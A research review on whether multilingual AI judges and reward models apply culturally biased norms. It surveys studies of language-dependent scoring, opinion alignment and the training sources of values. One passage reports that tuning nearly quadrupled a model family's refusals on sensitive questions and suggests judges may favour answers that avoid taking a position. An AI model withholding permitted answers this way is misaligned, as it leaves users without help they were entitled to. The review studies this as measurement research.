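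The language of the instructions can change a judge's score even when the answer stays the same. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four open judges in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Gemma's scores with the plain English instructions were unusually low, and every other prompting method also raised them, so much of its gain may have little to do with language. A developer who changed only the instructions could mistake either change in scores for a difference in local standards.

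### The same pairs in English and Chinese

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested pairwise choices, which are closer to preference labels. The test, Judge-LS, uses 419 English pairs in which one answer follows the instructions better. A model translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. It was told to preserve every mistake, because correcting the worse answer would have invalidated the label. Four judges compared the answers in both orders.

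| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in mixed text | Choices that changed from English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |

These accuracies give half credit for a tie. Without that credit, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 77.9% in English to 71.7% in Chinese, and it switched between right and wrong in 14.1% of comparisons. So it must have gone from right in English to wrong in Chinese in about 10% of comparisons, and from wrong to right in about 4%. We would expect changes in both directions from an unreliable judge that is somewhat worse at Chinese. Local norms can't explain them, because the better answer is the same in both languages.

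A judge can be more accurate in English without favouring English text. Yin also gave the four judges a good English answer alongside its Chinese translation, and they declared a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they picked a winner, all four chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku chose Chinese in 15.0% of all comparisons and English in 2.6%.

### M-RewardBench and later judges

The standard test across many languages is M-RewardBench, which Gureja, Miranda and colleagues made from an English set of preference pairs (*M-REWARDBENCH*, 2024). It has about 2,870 items in each of 23 languages and covers chat, safety and reasoning, with a smaller section on translation. Gureja and colleagues state that they translated the text with Google Translate, although *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* describes it as the work of professional human translators. People then evaluated the translations,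 and the team removed items with several errors or with content tied to English, such as a request for rhymes for "moon".

In 2024 the best judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which picked the preferred answer 83.5% of the time on average. Its scores varied little across languages, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, with 83.7% in Arabic, 83.2% in Hindi and 83.1% in Chinese. The best trained reward model averaged 76.2% and varied more, from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. Prompted judges scored about 3% lower on average than on the English original, and the other kinds of reward model scored more than 8% lower.

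Newer judges have beaten these scores. Zhang and colleagues found that both a Skywork reward model and a Qwen3.6 judge used for *CROCO* beat the 2024 results. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues reported in October 2025 that their judge mR3, trained on 72 languages, led multilingual tests of reward models. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) then reported the best M-RewardBench result yet for a judge with downloadable weights, using a model with only eight billion parameters.

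A panel of judges doesn't necessarily do better. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had five judges score 1,500 M-RewardBench items in each of seven languages. The panel matched the benchmark's labels 68.7% of the time, and 76.6% after a correction for each judge's unusual leniency or severity in particular languages. The correction compares the judges with one another, so it needs no human labels but can't detect a shift that all the judges share. If every judge in a panel applied the same foreign norm to Arabic, their agreement could be mistaken for accuracy.

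M-RewardBench doesn't test cultural preferences, as Gureja and colleagues acknowledge, and their quality checks may have removed some from the data. Native speakers at first agreed with the original English labels on 84.1% of a sample in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. The researchers traced most disagreements to safety items on which an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. They classed these as annotation errors and, after talking to the annotators, revised the labels to fit what the items were meant to test. The revisions and filtering raised agreement to between 94% and 98%.

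That is reasonable for testing whether judges recognise a safe answer. But for some of these items, the better answer depends on how cautious an assistant should be. In one Indonesian example, a user with anxiety asks about preparing valerian or kava, and one answer gives guidance while the other refuses. People in two countries could reasonably disagree about which is better, and a benchmark with one label for all languages would mark one side as wrong.

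### Higher scores in Hindi

A judge can be accurate on M-RewardBench and still give the same content very different scores in different languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tested four prompted judges and four reward models on the same content in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least favoured languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. The reward models also favoured Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and gave English the lowest scores. In a further test of newer judges, the range was up to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B on safety items.

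In general, the less text a language has online, the higher its scores. By contrast, other researchers cite Fu and Liu's work as evidence that judges mark such languages down. The choice of answers could account for the difference. All of Fu and Liu's answers were correct, so a judge that misread one could only mark it too low. M-RewardBench also includes bad answers, and a judge that overlooks their faults will mark them too high. The study itself links high scores to uncertainty, since judges tended to give higher scores to text they found harder to predict. But the language still affected the scores after the researchers had taken this into account.

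If a judge gives every Hindi answer a bonus, the bonus cancels out when it compares two Hindi answers, so preference labels within one language are largely unaffected. But the bonus can change which answers pass a fixed score cut-off. One item asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the better answer questions the premise. A Skywork reward model preferred that answer in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the Ukrainian version passed a cut-off that the English one failed. With one cut-off for all languages, the share of answers that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

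The shift therefore matters most to developers who use scores directly, for example to keep only answers rated above 4. It matters less to those who follow the procedure in *Apertus 1.5* and pair the best and worst answers to the same prompt. Even then, the bonus may not cancel completely, because scores cannot exceed 5. If two answers deserve 4.8 and 4.2 and the judge adds half a point to both, they score 5.0 and 4.7, which halves the gap.

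Zhang and colleagues found that reward models also scored CARB's cultural answers inconsistently across prompt languages, although the better models were more consistent. A Hindi answer about a wedding may therefore get a high score even if the judge gives no particular weight to Indian customs.

### Pairs that mix languages

A judge's bonus for one language doesn't cancel out when the two answers are in different languages, as can happen when a model sometimes replies in English to a question in Hindi. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on such pairs, using translated exam questions with one right and one wrong answer. They compared each judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English with its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language. For example, a judge that scored 85% in the first case and 75% in the second would have a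 ten-point lean towards English.

Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, Aya Expanse still almost always leaned towards the English answer, M-Prometheus almost always leaned towards the non-English one, and the other judges' preferences varied with the language. Familiar wording explained only part of these preferences, because language still had an effect when the answers were equally predictable to the judge.

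Yin's judges, by contrast, slightly preferred Chinese. But they compared equivalent answers and could call a tie, whereas Zhou and colleagues made the judge choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Neither result supports a general rule that judges prefer English text. If a judge did prefer English, a developer using it could end up with an assistant that answers Hindi speakers in English. That would be a serious fault, but it wouldn't show that the judge applied English-speaking norms.

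When both answers were in the same language, Zhou and colleagues found that judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering, and largest in the humanities and social sciences, including psychology and economics. The larger gaps are better evidence that judges have trouble with less technical language, or with subjects that depend more on context, than that cultures clash. The questions are translated from an exam and keep the original answer key in every language, so a judge that adapted to a local point of view would gain nothing and might score lower.

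### Whether opinions move towards the speakers

Studies that ask models about values bear more directly on norms. In an early one, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls, and gave it to one of Anthropic's models. In English, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the researchers translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers still weren't closest to those of the languages' speakers. In Russian, for example, they resembled American and Canadian opinion more than Russian opinion.

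Naming a country had a stronger effect, but it didn't always make the model's answers more accurate. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable", while the model by default gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model raised the probability to 73.9%, which increased its error from about 30 percentage points to about 43.

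The translation test left a gap, because a model can move some way towards Russian opinion and still be closer to American opinion. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the movement itself. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and used each model's English answers as the starting point:

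movement = distance from English answer to speakers − distance from translated answer to speakers

Distances run from 0 to 1, and a positive result means the model's answer moved closer to the answers of people interviewed in that language. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt, still in the local language, asked the model to predict how a person from a named country would answer.

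| Model | Size of change in answers, language only | Movement towards speakers, language only | Movement when predicting for a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

This is the clearest evidence on whether models adapt to a language. Changing the language changed the models' answers but hardly brought them closer to the speakers' views, and three of the four models ended up slightly further away. Most models did much better when asked to predict local opinion, so they evidently contained information about it that their other answers didn't reflect. Stating only that the user came from the country had a smaller effect, between −0.007 and 0.038.

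Some models shifted in the expected direction, though the averages don't show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares 21 models with people in five countries and reports that some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses in Hindi. Given India's position on the cultural map, the shift towards survival values is a move towards local values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, when both prompts named the user's country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice about 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist. The advice was already too individualist on average, so the change of language probably brought Claude closer to local opinion and took Gemini further from it.

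Other tests also found small or uneven effects. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares models in English and Chinese on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. GPT and DeepSeek each changed significantly on two dimensions, but most other comparisons showed no significant change. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option and could therefore serve as a judge. They told it to answer as various Saudis and Americans, and it distinguished the two nationalities less when asked in Arabic. Measured in the direction of the real difference between the two countries, its answers covered 87% of the gap in English but only 62% in Arabic.

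### Everyday behaviour and moral choices

Values surveys ask about broad matters such as religion, but many preference pairs concern smaller points of conduct. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 situations by over 25,000 people in 90 societies. Each situation paired a behaviour, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, with a setting. The models estimated the average rating in each society, and the differences they estimated between societies were less than half as large as the real ones.

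The researchers repeated part of the test in local languages for 16 societies, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale five points wide. To see whether the extra variation was accurate, they also combined four societies with four languages. The variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a particularly good comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries in English or Arabic. Switching to Arabic could hardly have helped, since a user writing in Arabic could be from either country.

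Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming any society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closer to the model's own estimates for the United States than to its estimates for any other society, and for the fourth the United States came second. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also close. This is better evidence of an English-speaking default than the cultural map provides, but the default is based on the models' estimates of American ratings. When the models' ratings were compared with those people actually gave, the United States was only between the 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies.

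Moral dilemmas are more like judging because they require a verdict. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models in 107 languages whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, and compared the models' choices with about 40 million human responses. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals' lives in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.45, its distance from human choices was 0.38 for Chinese, 0.51 for Hindi, 0.54 for Arabic and 0.58 for English. A bias towards English speakers' norms doesn't predict that order. But the human choices used for comparison also change with the language, so the low score for Chinese doesn't show that asking in Chinese brought the model closer to Chinese opinion.

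Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, had 13 open models decide whether actions were morally permissible, and compared the verdicts with judgements collected from native speakers of each language. The models' F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Applying English-speaking norms in every language could produce these differences, but so could poor command of Arabic and Hindi, especially as some of the models were very small.

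The study also tested the models on Chinese moral questions, which Chinese annotators had labelled and the researchers translated into the other languages. Asking in Chinese made little difference to how well the models matched the Chinese labels. They did best in Russian, with an F1 of 0.51, and slightly better in English than in Chinese. If asking in Chinese made a model apply Chinese norms, the models should have done best in Chinese.

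### Telling adaptation from noise

Only the studies of opinions, everyday behaviour and moral choices provide evidence about norms. The low kappas, the reversed choices in Judge-LS, the high scores for Hindi and the lean towards one language in mixed pairs are all measurement error, because the verdict changed while the quality of the answer stayed the same. The evidence about norms suggests that language alone is a weak and unreliable cue to local norms. Models answer differently in Arabic or Hindi, but not consistently more like speakers of those languages. This is a reason not to expect a multilingual judge to apply local norms when it reads a local language, but it doesn't show that the judge applies American ones, since many of its answers shift in no particular direction.

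A direct test would be to translate pairs of responses that differ in norms and count how often the judge's choice changes in each direction. Suppose a judge compares 400 pairs about family decisions, first in English and then in Hindi, and changes its choice on 56 of them (14%, about the same rate as GPT-4.1 Mini in Chinese). If 28 changes go towards deference and 28 away from it, the judge is merely unstable. If 45 go towards deference and 11 away, its share of deferential choices rises by 8.5 percentage points, and random changes would almost never split so unevenly.

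The judge that guessed on 40% of Hindi pairs would also produce a lopsided split. It rarely chose deference in English, so guessing would change about 56 choices towards deference and only 24 away from it. Control pairs that differ only in quality would reveal the guessing. If the judge picked the better answer 90% of the time in English, its accuracy in Hindi would fall to about 74%, while a judge that understood Hindi and had adapted to it would stay near 90%.

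## Whether English training is the cause

If a judge favoured English-speaking norms in every language, those norms could come from its pretraining text, from later tuning, or from the written instructions it follows when judging. English text wouldn't necessarily be the cause. Tuning includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training on preference labels. The source matters because a developer can rewrite instructions at once and pay for new labels, but would have to build a new model to change the pretraining text.

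Each source should produce a different result when a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. In the table, "base model" means the model a developer builds a judge from.

| If the norms come from | They should change with | They should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A different base model | New labels on the same base model |
| Tuning data | New example answers or labels | A different base model |
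| Written instructions | A reworded prompt | A different base model or new tuning data |

The language of a text also doesn't always match the culture whose norms it expresses. A Hindi translation of an American advice column carries American norms, and an Indian newspaper written in English may express Indian ones. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to tag 5.6 million pieces of training data by language, place and cultural content. Among English web pages with cultural content tied to a place, the United States was the most common place (18%), followed by India (8%). The tags record what a text is about, not who wrote it, but English training text clearly covers much more than English-speaking countries.

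### What a judge inherits from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of that base model affects the scores. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score a long list of one-word answers. Psychologists had already sorted many of these words into agency words, which concern individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and communion words, which concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

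Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma. But the Llama-based models' ten top-scoring answers still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models' top ten included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical labels and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with a different set of labels, the two models came close together after roughly 100,000 pairs. In an exploratory run, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs.

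Since only the base model differed, this is firm evidence that judges inherit preferences from it. It is weaker evidence that the preferences come from pretraining text, because the developers had already tuned the base models. Christian and colleagues therefore checked the purely pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma and found the same difference in the probabilities these models gave to the words, so at least part of the difference must predate tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares models before and after tuning, and concludes that moral distinctions form during pretraining and that tuning selectively rearranges them.

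None of this shows that English training is responsible. Llama and Gemma are both English-trained, yet they differ, so English training doesn't produce a single set of values. Gemma is also American, like Llama, which weakens the case for attributing Llama's "freedom" to American individualism and Qwen's communion to Chinese culture. The questions were also all in English and asked for one word, which is a very different task from choosing between two pieces of advice in Hindi.

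### Whether multilingual models work in English

English would be more directly linked to a judge's norms if models translated every language into English internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a word. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers to find the word each is closest to.

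Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four open models write sentences in several languages. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it had for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which officially supports the most languages of the four. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom appeared for grammatical words.

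The researchers also changed the models' internal activity directly. Subtracting a model's activity for "hate" from its activity for "love" gives a direction that can be added during processing to make the output more about love. Directions taken from English sentences changed the topic of French, German, Dutch and Mandarin output more reliably than directions taken from sentences in those languages. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English-like activity affects what the model writes.

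Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to translation. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) argues that models work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, without first translating the prompt. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises the later findings as an internal preference for English. However, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports that models whose training data includes a large share of Japanese process Japanese text partly or entirely in Japanese.

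Relying on English internally could plausibly affect a judge's norms. If a model processes the Hindi word for a wedding through a concept learned mostly from English text, it may treat the event as the couple's affair and overlook the families. But these studies measured words and topics, not values, and a model can use a concept learned from English without adopting English-speaking norms. In the study by Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o matched Jordanian opinion closely once the prompt named Jordan, even though the whole exchange was in English.

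Using less English internally doesn't guarantee a weaker preference for English text either. Aya 23 relied on English least of the four models, but its successor, Aya Expanse, almost always favoured the English answer when Zhou and colleagues gave it pairs of answers in two languages.

### How tuning changed models' fit to different countries

Some of the first evidence about tuning came from *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). It compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages, using 245 opinion questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows, in percentage points of similarity, how much closer Llama 2's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries. A negative figure means the answers were closer to opinion in the other country.

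| Country | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models followed similar trends. Their fit to Germany and Australia didn't change significantly relative to the United States, so the shift was towards a group of richer Western countries, not just the United States.

These models are now old, and Ryan and colleagues compared versions that developers had already released. The example answers, labels and training methods all changed between stages, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the shift. The share of English in the example answers doesn't stand out as the cause, because Zephyr (99.9% English) and Tülu (86.9%) moved in the same direction. They had different base models, however, so this is only a rough comparison.

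Ryan and colleagues also tested a judge, the Starling reward model, on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They filled in each country's name as the answer and ranked the countries by score. For the countries included in Gallup's polls of Americans, Starling's ranking correlated with American opinion at 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll. GPT-4 had supplied the preference labels used to train Starling, so any American influence came through those synthetic labels or the base model, not directly from American annotators. The study did not compare the ranking with polls from other countries, and people in many of them might also put Canada and Japan near the top and North Korea last.

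The language model tuned with Starling did not adopt this order. Its ranking of countries stayed close to those of other models in the Mistral family, perhaps because few of the tuning prompts called for opinions about countries.

### Which part of tuning matters

To separate the possible influences on a model's stances, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama and Qwen base models on one of two popular sets of example answers, WildChat or Alpaca. They tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. WildChat consists of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and most of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and most of its relevant answers support whatever the question is about.

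The models learned the stances expressed in their examples, often early in training. In a small Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Both sets of examples were in English, so the language can't explain the difference.

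Preference labels usually changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues trained the models further on two standard preference sets, in which the chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in style and seldom in stance. They call the change minimal, though on climate change two of the three training methods they tried raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 and 27 points. They also wrote pairs whose answers took opposite stances, and DPO on these pairs shifted the models considerably, most of all towards stances the models already favoured.

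In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained models on eleven mixtures of the groups' answers. On the questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the mixture did. If most of a labelling team came from one country, a judge trained on its labels could therefore end up more one-sided than the team. However, the experiment compared groups within the United States, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be between countries.

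Later tuning can also train a model to withhold opinions it would otherwise give. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models' answers with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. In one open model family, refusals on sensitive questions nearly quadrupled between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, while the answers the model still gave matched local opinion at least as well as before. A judge model with this tendency might favour answers that avoid taking a position. That would produce the lean towards noncommittal answers that *EVALUESTEER* can't separate from secular values, but *The Alignment Veto* didn't test judging.

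### How little cultural material reaches tuning

Sahu and colleagues suggest why tuning might fail to correct what a model learned in pretraining. They measured how much of the data at each stage has recognisable cultural content, including food, holidays and customs as well as values.

| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 12.1% |
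| UltraFeedback | Preference labels | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a decline in the cultural share at every stage, but their figures show a higher share in the preference data than in the example answers. The four datasets also don't come from one model's training. The pretraining sample deliberately gave more weight to languages other than English, so its figure may not apply to a typical model's training mix. For the other three sets, the tags cover only the prompts. The contrast between pretraining and the later stages is still large. The later stages contain more mathematics, code and science, which partly explains it, but the cultural share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci Instruct and 36% in UltraFeedback.

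A shortage of cultural material would help differences between base models survive tuning, as they did in Christian and colleagues' work, but it can't explain why a judge would lean towards one country. India was the most frequently mentioned place in both CulturaX and Dolci Instruct, but these mentions evidently don't give a model Indian opinions.

Training on more of the existing cultural material may not help much. Sahu and colleagues further trained a multilingual model on the cultural part of a translated version of Dolci Instruct. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on a test of local etiquette and fell by 0.8 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. In a separate experiment, they kept all the data and added labels for culture, place and subject, which raised the etiquette score by 8 points. The way the data is organised may therefore matter as well as the amount.

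### What written instructions can explain

The secular lean in *EVALUESTEER* appeared in reward models as well as prompted judges. Reward models receive no written instructions when they score an answer, so the wording of a judging prompt can't be the whole cause. However, the criteria given to whoever labelled a reward model's training pairs could still have affected its scores.

Instructions can nevertheless change the values a model expresses. Wedgwood and colleagues kept each model, question and language the same and changed only how the prompt mentioned a country. When they told GPT-5.4 to answer as if it came from the country, its answers moved 0.031 closer to local opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked it to predict a local person's answer instead, its answers moved more than twice as far. Claude's answers moved closer to local opinion by about the same amount with either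 wording.

The gains varied by subject. Predicting local answers moved GPT-5.4 closer to local opinion by 0.187 on religion and science, while Qwen moved slightly away from it on democracy and on trust in institutions. An instruction to apply Egyptian norms might therefore work for a question about prayer but not for one about the courts.

These results show that instructions can override a default, but they don't show where the default comes from.

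### Models built for one country

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian-built models with six global ones. On 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, none of the Indian models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and three leaned significantly towards American opinion. One of the three, Sarvam-M, leaned further towards American opinion than the model it was built on, which came from the French company Mistral. These results are some evidence against the idea that the origin of the training data decides a model's norms. If it did, models built for India or the Arab world should fit local opinion better than American models do.

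Four of the Indian models could be compared directly with their base models on questions about Indian culture. Accuracy fell in three cases, for example from 57% to 45%, and rose from 50% to 53% in the fourth. Training on Indian-language text therefore doesn't reliably add knowledge of Indian culture. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of Indian material in pretraining, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by varying the pretraining text.

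Leaning towards American opinion isn't the same as copying it. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans answered "very bad", while Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 98%. On the shift index, a model that copied Americans would score 1, but Sarvam-M overshoots them:

(0.17 − 0.98) / (0.17 − 0.63) ≈ 1.8

Some of the excess arises because models often put nearly all their probability on one option, whatever the subject.

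Wedgwood and colleagues compared three smaller regional models with four large ones. The table shows how far each model's answers moved towards local opinion when it was asked to predict how a local person would answer.

| Language | Regional model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Jais 2: −0.022 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.088 |
| Russian | YandexGPT 5 Lite: 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
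| Hindi | Airavata: 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.042 |

The measure that makes the regional models look worse may be unfair to them. It records how far each model moved from its own English answers, so a model that began close to local opinion had less room to improve. The figures don't show that Jais ended up further from Arab opinion than GPT-5.4 did. The regional models were also much smaller, so their results can't separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of its size.

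### Why Chinese-built judges might lean the same way

The Qwen-based judges in *EVALUESTEER* shared the secular lean, and in Lee and colleagues' comparison of image ratings, judges from both countries were closer to the Chinese raters. Neither result suggests that a judge follows the norms of its developer's country. Results from Wedgwood and colleagues also suggest that models from the two countries have a similar default. When Qwen predicted British, Canadian and American opinion, its answers were slightly further from opinion in those countries than its ordinary English answers were. The American models also gained little there. All of these models may have started fairly close to English-speaking opinion, leaving little to correct.

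Training on shared synthetic data could make models lean the same way, and this explanation has the best experimental support. Liu and colleagues trained small models, including a Qwen, on the output of Llama models that already favoured one group's opinions. The small models picked up the preference even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on GPT-3.5's conversations made both Llama and Qwen models more neutral. A Chinese developer who trained a model on American models' answers to coding or science questions could therefore import some of their values unintentionally. These experiments show that values can spread this way, but they don't show that this happened in any particular commercial model.

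**Shared web text** is harder to assess. It could give models from different countries a common starting point, but Christian and colleagues found lasting differences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so any overlap in their text didn't make them alike. The judges could also lean the same way for different reasons. China is one of the more secular countries on the cultural map, so a Qwen judge might learn from Chinese text to leave out God, while a Llama judge learned the same thing from English text. This explanation would fit national pride less well, because the judges marked that down too, and Chinese text would have to be unusually unpatriotic to teach a Qwen judge to do so.

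The **educated annotators** explanation has the least support of the three. Graduates in Beijing and San Francisco may well share some secular and liberal views, and Liu and colleagues found that models take on the answers of whichever education group dominates their tuning data. But the reward models Elle tested were most similar to people with less formal education. Much preference data also now comes from models, and annotators could influence that data only through the judge that labelled it.

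### Controlled comparisons and correlations

Only some of these links come from experiments in which researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Christian and colleagues: same labels, different base models | Controlled, for one-word answers in English |
| Example answers | Bhatia and colleagues: same base model, different examples | Controlled, for models' stances |
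| Opinions in the tuning data | Liu and colleagues: eleven mixtures of two groups' answers | Controlled, for American groups |
| Instructions that name a country | Wedgwood and colleagues: same model, different wording | Controlled, for survey answers |
| Tuning as a whole | Ryan and colleagues: released models before and after | Before and after, with several changes at once |
| Scarce cultural material | Sahu and colleagues: share of each dataset | Mostly correlation |
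| Developer's country | Agarwal and colleagues; Wedgwood and colleagues | Mostly correlation |
| Amount of English in pretraining | Schut and colleagues: four models with different language mixes | Correlation, and only with internal English |

The claim that English training is the cause depends on the last row, and none of these studies varied the amount of English while keeping everything else the same. A fair test would also have to separate the effect of the language from the effect of who wrote the text. Researchers could pretrain four copies of a small model on American or Indian writing, each in English or in Hindi translation, and tune all four in the same way. If the copies trained on Indian writing favoured Indian norms in both languages, the cause would be the writers rather than English. If both English copies favoured American norms, including the one trained only on Indian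 writing, the cause would be English itself.

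## Whether surveys and native raters are a sound standard

Every test of whether a judge imposes its norms compares the judge's labels with a record of local norms, so errors in that record can lead to wrong conclusions about the judge. Researchers take the record either from a values survey or from native raters. A survey can reach a representative sample of a country, but it measures values in general, while a preference label concerns one answer to one prompt. Native raters compare actual answers, but they are rarely typical speakers of their language.

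### From a questionnaire to a concrete situation

Yao and colleagues tested whether people's survey answers predict which values they put first in a particular situation. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two standard questionnaires, one on Schwartz's ten basic values and one on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. They then chose questions people might ask a chatbot, on subjects such as family, work and religion. They could keep a question only if they found it realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they picked the relevant values, ranked them and wrote an answer to match.

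A language model assigned each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten. The researchers then took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently and checked whether the questionnaire gave the same order. Suppose a man's questionnaire places tradition above self-direction, but he ranks self-direction first when the question is whether to leave the family business. The questionnaire's order is wrong for that pair. Across the dataset, its order was right for about 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

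The method probably explains some of this failure. A principle such as looking after one's parents could count as benevolence, tradition or conformity, and every doubtful assignment pushes the result towards 50%. The scoring also ignored how participants ranked the values below their top one.

A bigger reason is that the values that matter depend largely on the subject of the question. Yao and colleagues gave ten values weights that added up to 1. Conformity outweighed self-direction by 0.201 to 0.153 in questions about law and rights, but self-direction outweighed conformity by 0.361 to 0.115 in questions about personal life choices, so no single ranking can be right about both subjects.

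A survey could still help test a judge, even if it can't predict which value a question will make most prominent. The test depends on whether Koreans and Americans would answer the *same* question differently, and a survey might predict that. The 53% is a good reason not to infer labels directly from the cultural map, but a weaker reason to stop using surveys to find topics on which two populations are likely to disagree.

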